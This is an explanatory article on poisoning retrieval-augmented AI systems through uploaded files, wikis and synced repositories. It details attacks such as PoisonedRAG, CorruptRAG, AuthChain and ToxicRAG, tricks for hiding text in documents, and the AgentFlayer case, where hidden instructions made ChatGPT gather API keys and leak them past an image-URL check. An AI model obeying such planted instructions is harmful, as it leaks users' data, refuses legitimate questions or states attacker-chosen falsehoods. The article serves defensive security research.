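# How attackers get documents into retrieval-augmented AI systems through uploads, wikis and synced workplace repositories

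## How a contributed document becomes part of an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks out passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents called the *knowledge base*. A language model, an AI system that writes by continuing the text it receives, then gets those passages along with the question and writes an answer. The knowledge base might hold a few files that one person uploaded, an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, or most of a company's documents.

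Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and connected a search over those passages to a text-generating model that is small by today's standards. One advantage they reported was that an operator can update the answers by swapping the documents, without retraining the model.

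An attacker who can change the documents can change the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an attacker does not need to alter the model or the prompt that the user sees.

A *contribution route*, or *contribution vector*, is any way a person can add to or change what a RAG system retrieves. ("Vector" here is unrelated to the numerical vectors used in search software.) A *contributor* is a person or program whose text enters the knowledge base. People can be contributors without knowing it.

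### From file to answer

Suppose an applicant emails a CV to a company, and a recruiter saves it in a folder that the company's AI assistant can search.

**Arrival.** In some systems, a person uploads each file by hand. In others, a *connector*, software that links the AI system to a store such as SharePoint or Google Drive, gives the system access to the files without anyone choosing to add the CV in particular. Microsoft's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* describes programs that pull in documents from more than ten kinds of data source, and a set-up that searches SharePoint directly when a user asks a question. If the connector copies files, the CV exists both in the original folder and in the *index*, the searchable copy of the knowledge base, which can lag behind the originals.

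**Text extraction.** Software strips the layout from the file and keeps the characters. It may extract words that a recruiter looking at the CV can't see, because a file can contain hidden text. Web pages can too. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions aimed at AI systems. Roughly 70% of them were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't show.

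The system splits the text into passages. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring passages, so most sentences of a long file enter the index twice. A short CV may fit into a single passage. Because a search returns passages, it may return a figure from page nine of a longer document without the warning on page one that the document is a draft.

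**Embedding.** A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An older OpenAI tool used 256 numbers per passage, according to OpenAI's *File search*. The question goes through the same kind of conversion.

**Ranking.** The system now compares the question's numbers with those of every passage, or uses a shortcut that approximates this. In the notation of Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, the score of a passage $T$ for a question $Q$ is

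$$S(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the conversions into numbers. Sim is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, lower as they diverge. The $k$ passages with the highest scores go forward, and the rest play no part in the answer.

OpenAI illustrates the score with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three example sentences. The sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores highest, at 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with the question but scores lowest, at 28%. The score tracks subject matter well but doesn't measure truth or authorship, so a sentence that gave the wrong year for the landing would presumably score about as high as the correct one. Real products add other steps to the search. OpenAI's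 older tool, for example, rewrote the question, split complicated questions into several searches, mixed in a keyword search and then reordered the results. These steps also aim at relevance.

**Insertion.** The system places the top-ranked passages in the prompt, the full text that the model receives, alongside the question and the operator's standing instructions. Lewis and colleagues joined the passage and question end to end. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 passages by default and can return up to 50, each with its score and the name of its source file.

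**Answer.** The model writes a reply from everything in the prompt and from what it learned in training, and it can be hard to tell which of these it used. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. As Lu and colleagues stress, a planted passage must therefore be selected by the search, and the model must then adopt its claim over anything else in the prompt or from training.

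*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two trust boundaries on this path, which are points where the level of trust changes. Outside documents cross the first when they enter storage, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Published research covers attacks at the first boundary far more than defences there. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 start by planting content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers intervene at that stage.

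### Four roles

The CV example involves four roles. The *author*, here the applicant, wrote the text. The *uploader*, the recruiter, put it where the system could find it. The *operator*, the company's IT department, runs the system. The *reader*, a hiring manager looking for suitable candidates, asks a question and gets the answer.

One person can hold several of these roles. A student who uploads her own lecture notes and asks questions about them is author, uploader and reader, so anything false she plants mostly misleads her. The uploader can also be a program, such as a connector that copies a folder overnight. In that case, the author may not know that the text was copied, and the operator has never looked at it.

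*DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoning with a single document, assumes that the operator controls the search component, the model and the standing instructions. The contents of the knowledge base, however, may still come from editors, third parties and colleagues. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that in an ordinary chat with a language model, the person who writes the prompt is usually also the one who sees the response. With shared documents, text written by one person can affect the response another person sees, and most of the risk comes from this.

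### False statements and embedded instructions

The applicant could abuse the CV in two quite different ways.

If a job applicant lies in his CV about having a degree, the system may retrieve the claim and repeat it to the hiring manager as a fact. The software would still be working as intended, because its job is to report what the documents contain.

An attacker could also put an instruction in the document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing the recruiter's system to approve the candidate. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of only using the content as information.

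*Knowledge poisoning* means adding or changing documents so that the system gives the answers an attacker wants. The term describes the attacker's aim, so it overlaps with injection, which is a method. An attacker can poison a knowledge base with false statements, instructions, or both.

The distinction between instructions and lies matters, even though either can give the hiring manager a bad recommendation, because a defence against instructions can be nearly useless against lies. Rai, an independent researcher, trained a small model to read a question together with the retrieved text and flag malicious instructions. In testing, it caught 99.4% of them and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of harmless texts. But it flagged only two of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark of fluent, fabricated answers. The same model without the special training flagged 14.3% of those passages.

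Rai seems right to read this as a limit of the detector's scope, since the false passages contain no instructions for it to find. The 99.4% figure warrants some caution because the training and test examples came from the same synthetic generator and nobody tried to evade the detector.

Whether an instruction is an attack also depends on where it appears. A command to delete earlier output belongs in a disk utility's manual but is out of place in a news article. Rai built 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one setting and an attack in the other. The trained detector classified both halves correctly in 75% of the pairs, while a keyword filter did so in 17.5%.

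A planted lie or instruction has no effect until the search selects it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier (2026)* reports a test of this with an instruction meant to force the same one-word reply to any question. When the researchers left out the part of the text written to match searches, the system never retrieved the document and the attack never worked.

### Wrong answers, leaked data, refused answers

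Xu and colleagues classify harm to RAG systems as computer security traditionally does, by the property the attacker damages. A loss of *integrity* means the system retrieves, states or acts on content the attacker chose. A loss of *confidentiality* means protected material leaks. A loss of *availability* means the system refuses or fails to answer legitimate questions.

The CV could be used to damage integrity, confidentiality or availability. A false degree damages integrity. An instruction to include other applicants' salary demands in a reply, or to send them to an outside address, damages confidentiality. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called *exfiltration*, and it requires the system to have some channel to the outside. Text that leads the system to decline every question about a rival candidate damages availability. Because a refusal looks like caution, this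 attack might go unnoticed for a while.

False statements mostly threaten integrity. Embedded instructions can threaten all three properties, and the risk is greater when the system can take actions as well as write text. Xu and colleagues note that any of these harms can escalate into an unsafe action. For example, a recruiting assistant that only summarises CVs can mislead a manager, but if it can also send email, it can send a rejection to a rival candidate.

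### The confused deputy

The pattern behind embedded instructions is older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and because the compiler was allowed to write there, the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

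The user could not have done this alone. The user supplied the file name, but the compiler had the authority to open the file. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program like this one, with more authority than the person who tricks it into using that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no reference to give the compiler.

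A RAG system fits the description closely. The assistant can read the whole recruitment folder, and perhaps much else, none of which the applicant can read. If the assistant carries out an instruction in his CV, he is using access that nobody gave him.

Language models are prone to this because they receive the operator's instructions, the reader's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that applications of this kind "blur the line between data and instructions", and they demonstrated attacks on Bing chat. That product has since been discontinued, but models still receive everything as a single stream of text. Developers label the different parts, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the models they examined infer who is speaking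 more from the style of a text than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but not a hard security boundary.

Whether anyone can build such a boundary is disputed. Databases had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command, until programmers began sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for commands. He calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a tricked system can do. The survey's outlook is more hopeful, and it lists designs to investigate, including marked regions of the prompt whose contents can never count as commands.

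*Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* points out that false data can still steer a system that follows no outside instructions. For example, an applicant who invents a degree can mislead the system without tricking it into misusing its authority.

### Three questions for every route

Anyone with an email address can get a document into the recruitment folder, although the folder's settings may list only the recruiters as people who can add files. The question of who can write to a folder covers authors as well as uploaders, and changes to existing documents as well as new ones.

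A file in a private chat can affect answers only for the person who put it there, while a file in a shared knowledge base can affect answers for anyone whose question brings it into the top few passages, provided the system lets that person retrieve it. The attacker doesn't always need to know the questions in advance. Xu and colleagues count 31 of their 64 attack papers as having a broad target, such as every future question about some company or topic, rather than a fixed list of known questions or records.

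Unlike a typed prompt, which affects one conversation, a planted passage persists across questions and sessions, and it can sit unused for months until somebody asks about its subject. Somebody has to notice the document before they can delete it, and even then the text may not disappear at once, because a copy can survive in the index. OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short period. A system that searches the original store directly has no such copy to clear.

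## How much harm a few contributed documents can do

An attacker who adds a handful of texts to a collection of millions can often choose the answer a RAG system gives to a particular question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described what they believe was the first attack of this kind. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

For the attack to work, a planted text has to outrank millions of others, and the model has to repeat its claim. The attacker also has to know roughly what people will ask and be able to write to the knowledge base. The experiments test the ranking and the reply quite thoroughly, at least for short factual questions, but they mostly assume that the attacker has this knowledge and access.

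### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The attacker in this study picks target questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". They can't read the knowledge base or send questions to the language model. In the *black-box* setting, they also can't inspect or query the search component. In the *white-box* setting, they have its parameters, which is plausible when the operator uses a public search component, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. In both settings, they can add $N$ short texts to the knowledge base for each question.

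Write $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ for the target questions, $R_1, \dots, R_M$ for the false answers, $\mathcal{D}$ for the clean knowledge base and $\Gamma$ for the set of planted texts. $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ stands for the $k$ passages that the search returns for $Q_i$ once the planted texts are in place. The attacker looks for the $\Gamma$ that solves

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

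The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system answers $R_i$ and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the *attack success rate*, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

The attacker can't solve this directly without seeing the model or the other passages, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that an attacker can work on one text at a time. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted text must be among the $k$ passages the search returns for the question. The *generation condition* is that the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only passage it receives.

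These conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would score very well in the search, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues build each text from a part that matches the question, which in the black-box setting is the question itself, and a passage of about 30 words in which GPT-4 states the false answer as fact. The attacker tests the passage on their own model and has GPT-4 write a new one if that model doesn't give the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts per text on average.

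The main result comes from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. In the black-box setting, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 with five planted texts per question, or about one for every 536,000 clean passages. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which draws on 8.8 million web passages. Against seven other models, the attack succeeded between 88% and 97% of the time on Natural Questions. All eight models date from 2023, so these figures don't show how well the attack works on today's products.

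Two details make the 97% slightly less striking. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the target questions correctly, so some readers who got the attacker's answer would have got a wrong answer anyway. The researchers also counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This automatic count included a reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then named the real composer. When the researchers read the replies themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by a point.

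The researchers also tested each half of the planted text, the copied question and the false passage, on its own. On Natural Questions, copies of the question filled all five top search results, but the system gave the false answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question filled 48% of the top five results and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone succeeded every time, presumably because a passage on the right subject already resembles the question. So someone who writes a clear false statement about the right subject may not need any special technique.

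### Why a large collection protects so little

Suppose a company's knowledge base holds two million passages, and an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. The system passes the five highest-scoring passages to the model. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Place | Before the attack | With one planted text | With five planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 leave policy | 0.88 planted | 0.88 planted |
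| 2 | 0.74 staff FAQ | 0.82 leave policy | 0.86 planted |
| 3 | 0.71 old newsletter | 0.74 staff FAQ | 0.85 planted |
| 4 | 0.66 managers' guide | 0.71 old newsletter | 0.83 planted |
| 5 | 0.61 holiday rota | 0.66 managers' guide | 0.82 leave policy |

A single planted text gets into the top five results if it scores above 0.61, the score of the fifth-best clean passage. The other 1,999,995 passages don't affect that threshold. The company could add ten million more about payroll, marketing and office furniture without changing it, as long as each scored below 0.61 for this question. Only more passages about parental leave would raise it. With five planted texts, four get in. The lowest-scoring one, at 0.80, ranks below the real policy and misses the top five.

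A bigger collection therefore helps only to the extent that it covers the same subject more densely. Zou and colleagues checked this by reusing their target questions with a Wikipedia copy of 21,015,324 passages, nearly eight times the size of the Natural Questions collection. The attack's success rate on the Natural Questions targets fell from 97% to 95%. On the MS-MARCO targets, it rose from 91% to 94%, though the switch from web pages to Wikipedia changed the content as well as the size.

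A planted text also often faces little competition from the clean passages, because few of them are relevant to the query. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most of the queries, it judged fewer than three passages relevant. A planted text may therefore share the prompt with two passages that give the right answer and two that give no answer.

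Getting into the top five isn't the same as winning, however. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were planted and measured the success rate on Natural Questions:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

If these rates held for the parental leave question, the four planted texts would succeed about nine times in ten and the single one about half the time. The rates also show how loose the generation condition is, since a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own can still fail when the model also receives four clean passages.

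### One planted document

An attacker with one chance to edit a page or send a file can't fill the top five retrieved results. More recent work has therefore focused on making a single planted text determine the system's answer even when other retrieved texts outnumber it.

Zhang and colleagues call their version CorruptRAG. In their tests on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 52% to 69% of the time when limited to one planted text, so their argument that it works only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones seems overstated. CorruptRAG does better because its planted text mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. A model given both this text and the real leave policy may therefore discount the policy. One variant uses a fixed pattern for the planted text, and another has a language model rewrite it as ordinary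 prose. Across three benchmarks and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time.

CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can ask the system beforehand, although they also assume that the attacker can't query its language model. The requirement hardly matters for encyclopedia facts, which are easy to look up, but it may hinder an outsider who wants to falsify a company's internal figures.

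*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that also needs only one document. The paper identifies two obstacles that remain once the search has found that document. Models tend to favor answers that several passages repeat and answers that match what they learned in training. AuthChain's document covers every person, place and relationship in the question, so it reads as complete evidence, while the other passages each hold a fragment. It also includes a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The attack's average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

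ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, presents the false answer as an update to an outdated belief. The document describes what people used to believe, invents discoveries or policy changes that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly now agree on the new answer. The attack's success rate was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

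These results are weak evidence about large collections. Lu and colleagues put all 100 planted documents, one per target question, into each index. The Natural Questions index had only 115 to 127 clean passages, so planted documents made up almost half of it. The HotpotQA index had 200 clean passages and the MS-MARCO index 9,139. On MS-MARCO, the search returned at least one planted document for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on just over 60%. The model seems to have nearly always accepted the planted story when it received it, and retrieval seems to have been the harder step. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate test, the researchers increased the HotpotQA index to 100,000 clean documents and found that ToxicRAG's success varied less with index size than CorruptRAG's.

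| Attack | Planted texts per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 5 | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| AuthChain | 1 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (two sizes), DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
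| ToxicRAG (small indexes) | 1 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B |

The rows aren't directly comparable. When Lu and colleagues ran CorruptRAG on their own four models, it succeeded only 47% to 77% of the time on Natural Questions, well below the rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The two teams used different models and scoring methods. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge the replies and counted a success only if the reply presented the false claim as true, whereas the PoisonedRAG and AuthChain papers counted any reply that contained the false answer.

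### Filters that examine the text

Zou and colleagues tested several simple defences against PoisonedRAG, and none worked well. Operators may therefore be unable to catch planted texts by how they are written.

**Paraphrasing** rewords the question before the search runs. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts contain the question word for word, so the new wording might no longer match them. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Drops of about this size are expected, since embedding search matches meaning more than wording. On Natural Questions, paraphrasing had even less effect on CorruptRAG's fixed-pattern variant, whose success rate fell from 97% to 91%.

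**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given those before it. Gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Most of each planted text is prose by GPT-4, and the rest is a normal question. There is an oddity in the method, since the tool they name for the calculation is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities. The conclusion seems right all the same. Chang and colleagues, using GPT-2 to measure it, found an average perplexity of 33.4 for AuthChain's documents and 69.9 for PoisonedRAG's.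 HijackRAG, an attack that splices an explicit instruction into the text, averaged 381.1. A perplexity filter might well stop HijackRAG, but it has very little to go on with a well-written lie.

**Duplicate removal** made no difference, because the filter deleted only exact copies and GPT-4 had worded each text differently. A filter for near-copies would have been a fairer test, since all five texts for a question open with the same sentence, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who plants only one text.

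Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as the detector. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained an explicit instruction and cut that attack's success rate to 6%. Against CorruptRAG, it flagged clean texts more often (20%) than planted ones (10%). Rai's detector was also poor at catching false statements.

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against two RAG designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, that assess retrieved passages and try to set aside unhelpful ones. The attack still succeeded between 73% and 87% of the time, because its texts are relevant to the question. According to Xu and colleagues, many defences are designed to catch poison that looks unusual, but the newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection.

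The remaining defence in the PoisonedRAG tests was dilution, or retrieving more passages so that clean ones outnumber the planted ones. With 50 passages instead of five, and at most five of them planted, the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time, down from 99%. Dilution also makes every answer take more computation, and the attacker can respond by planting more passages. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of passages from five to 30, CorruptRAG was hardly affected. Defences that compare the content of several sources, instead of examining each text by itself, have had more success.

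### How far the results carry over

All of these attackers know the target question. Nobody outside a company knows exactly how an employee will phrase a query, but the exact phrasing doesn't matter much. When Chang and colleagues reworded the questions, AuthChain's success against GPT-4 went from 86% to 91% on HotpotQA and from 84% to 82% on MS-MARCO. The subject does matter, because planted texts rarely turn up for unrelated questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 such questions to a poisoned system, it retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker therefore has to guess what people will ask about, which is easy for a refund policy or a supplier's bank details and hard for an obscure internal project.

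Other attacks target a whole subject. In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe GASLITE, which tunes a text to rank highly for unseen questions about a concept, and MIRAGE, which has a language model play different kinds of user and generate the questions they might ask. Only two of the 56 defence papers in the survey address attacks with such broad targets.

The assumption of write access is harder to dismiss. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, websites and company insiders as ways in, but like the other three teams they ran their experiments on their own copies of the data. Lu and colleagues say outright that whether a real deployment would grant such access is outside their scope. The attack success rate is therefore a conditional figure. The chance that a reader gets the false answer is roughly

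$$P(\text{in the index}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{in the index}) \times P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

and the experiments set the first factor to 1. If moderators removed 19 out of 20 malicious edits before the system copied the page, an attack with a 97% success rate would work less than 5% of the time per attempt. An employee who can save files to a synced folder might face no such check. The first factor depends almost entirely on the route, and benchmark results can't supply it.

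Short factual questions are also easier to attack than many other questions, because each has one correct answer and the attacker only has to replace a name or a date. Longer interactions seem to help the defender. When Chang and colleagues added three rounds of related conversation before the target question, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 dropped from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. They suspect that the earlier turns supplied evidence for the correct answer. PoisonedRAG did worse against an *agent*, a model that decides for itself what to search for over several steps, with success rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

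Those are still high rates for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Complexity by itself doesn't protect the reader, since AuthChain did best on HotpotQA, the benchmark with the most complicated questions. Many of the answers worth falsifying are also short, such as an account number, a dose or a deadline. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their attack affects open-ended requests, such as a summary of a supplier's reliability.

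There is some evidence that newer models are harder to fool, but GPT-4o was still easily swayed by false claims that appeared to come from an authority. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and gave several models a mix of true and false documents. When half of the documents were plainly false, GPT-3.5 gave the false answer 37.6% of the time and GPT-4o 17.9%. With three true documents for every false one, GPT-4o's rate fell to 2.5%, but it rose to 46.1% when the false documents carried AuthChain's institutional endorsements and recent dates.

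Those questions also favoured the models, which could check the documents against what they had learned in training. No model has learned a particular company's parental leave policy, so it has no knowledge to check a false version against. Operators use RAG so that documents can override what the model learned in training, and a model that rejected every announcement of a change would also miss the genuine ones.

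None of these four papers tested a leading model of 2026. The most recent large model they tested is DeepSeek-V3-0324, from March 2025. The ToxicRAG paper appeared in September 2026 but used only models with four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Success rates could be much lower for today's best models, though the ranking step would be unchanged because it comes before the model.

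## Files that users upload

Usually, no moderator reviews an uploaded file before it enters the knowledge base. How much damage the file can do depends largely on its *scope*, the set of conversations in which the system can retrieve it. Depending on the product, the scope is usually one conversation, one user's library of saved files, a project that several people share, or an index that serves everyone in an organisation.

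Suppose a purchasing manager receives a compliance report from a software supplier. The report contains a false claim that the supplier holds a security certificate, in text that nobody reading it in Word would see.

A manager might upload a report that falsely says a supplier is certified. If she attaches it to one conversation and asks for a summary, the claim may appear in the summary, but only she reads it. If the report is in her library, the claim can resurface six months later, when she has forgotten the file and asks which suppliers are certified. In a shared project, the system can give the same false answer to colleagues who have never heard of the report. In a company-wide index, the claim can reach an auditor or the finance director, and the manager may not be able to delete the report.

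A wider scope also means the report competes with more documents to be retrieved. It may be the only document in a single conversation, while the company index includes everything else about the supplier. But a company may have very few documents about one supplier's certificates, so a wider scope probably adds far more readers than rival passages.

### Can users only harm themselves?

Many uploads can harm people other than the user who uploaded the file. Microsoft's bug bounty for Copilot, which pays people who report flaws, typically pays nothing for prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. That rule seems reasonable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the risk from uploads in general.

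| Case | Author | Uploader | Reader | Who the file can harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own file in a private chat | User | User | User | The user |
| A stranger's file in a private chat | Stranger | User | User | The user, and anyone whose data the user can open |
| A support attachment, later indexed for all staff | Customer | Customer | Staff | Staff and other customers |
| A file in a shared project | A member or an outsider | One member | All members | All members |

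The argument mostly holds for a user's own file in a private chat. But the user might paste a bad answer into a document that other people read, and planted instructions can make an assistant copy those instructions into the Word documents it writes.

A user who uploads a stranger's malicious file unknowingly carries out the stranger's attack on herself. The data at risk may belong to someone else. If a purchasing manager can open every supplier's contract, an instruction in one supplier's file could expose the prices that its competitors charge.

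A file uploaded for one reader can later become available to many more. Suppose a customer attaches a file to a support ticket for one support worker to read. A year later, the company indexes its old tickets so that staff can look up past solutions. This adds the customer's text to the staff knowledge base, even though nobody decided to let customers write to it.

Attackers can reach staff assistants through customer tickets. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Zenity, a security company, submitted malicious cases to a Salesforce customer service system. When Salesforce's AI assistant processed them, it could change the email addresses on all cases and so route customers' messages through the attacker's server. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw in July 2025. The attack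 took effect when the assistant processed the case, so the demonstration didn't test what happens after a company indexes old tickets.

In a shared project, a member can deliberately upload a malicious file, or add a stranger's file in good faith and expose everyone else to it. The argument therefore holds only when the same person writes the file, uploads it and reads the answers.

### Text that only the model reads

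Someone who checks a file before uploading it can miss hidden text. A Word file stores its text in stretches called runs, each with formatting such as font, size and colour. Text extraction discards that formatting, so the model receives white text in a one-point font as if it were ordinary visible text.

The supplier's report is based on an example in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026). The researchers put a false claim of certification under SOC 2 Type II, a common security audit, in text formatted with Word's own hidden-text setting. They put a second false claim, that the vendor had approval, in a drawing's alternative text, the description that screen-reading software reads aloud. Two widely used extraction tools, markitdown and python-docx, passed on the hidden certification claim as ordinary report content. The paper argues that this isn't a bug in the extractors,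 since the file contains the text and Word just doesn't display it.

Extraction can also drop text that people see. Tools for Word files can leave out headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. In another of the paper's examples, a manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in its footer, and an extractor that reads only the main body misses the limit. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. For example, a supplier could make a bold claim in the body and withdraw it in a footnote, so that a human reviewer sees both but the model receives only the claim.

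PDFs and web pages have similar gaps. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes earlier work on altered fonts, which make the letters on the page differ from the characters stored in the file. A rule against tiny or white text wouldn't catch this, because the text on the page has a normal size and colour. The paper treats such tricks as a mismatch between what a document displays and what software extracts, and argues for dealing with it at *ingestion*, when the system reads files in.

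A system can clean files at that stage. Before indexing, the test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can remove hidden text, off-screen text and characters that take up no space on the screen. Cleaning can also remove useful text, such as a chart's alternative text, which may be the only description of the chart that a text-only model receives. It doesn't remove false claims or instructions in plain view, which may be enough for an attacker if the uploader doesn't read the whole file.

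### When the victim uploads the attacker's file

Zenity Labs (2025) presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August 2025. The attack on ChatGPT used the Google Drive connector, and Zenity Labs explains how it worked in its post *AgentFlayer*.

The attacker writes an ordinary-looking document and adds instructions in tiny white text. The victim uploads it to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. In the hidden text, the attacker claims that nobody needs the summary and instructs the model to search the victim's Drive for API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to online services. The model then writes a reply containing an image whose web address includes the keys. When the victim's browser requests that address to display the image, it sends the keys to whoever runs the server.

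OpenAI had anticipated this trick, so ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt. They then used an image on a large cloud storage service that the check allowed. An account holder there could log every request for the image, and the keys appeared in the log.

Accounts of the attack differ on whether the victim had to upload the file. Zenity's summary page, also titled *AgentFlayer*, claims an attacker needed "just an email address". According to SecurityWeek, the attacker shared the file with the victim, who then had to ask ChatGPT to process it. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing was enough, because a harmless request about a recent meeting could trigger the hidden text. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) quotes an account in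 which the attacker shares the file or, alternatively, the victim uploads it.

In their post, the researchers document an attack that starts with an upload. They write that all the user needs to do is "upload a naive looking file from an untrusted source". Sharing a file with the victim could plausibly work too, if the connector searches files that other people have shared and the search selects the attacker's file. Either way, the victim has to ask ChatGPT something first, so the "0click" in the post's title is accurate only in the sense that the victim doesn't have to click anything afterwards.

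OpenAI quickly patched the flaw, and The Decoder notes that the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. It also notes that the underlying method remained possible, which a 2026 test on a different product seems to support.

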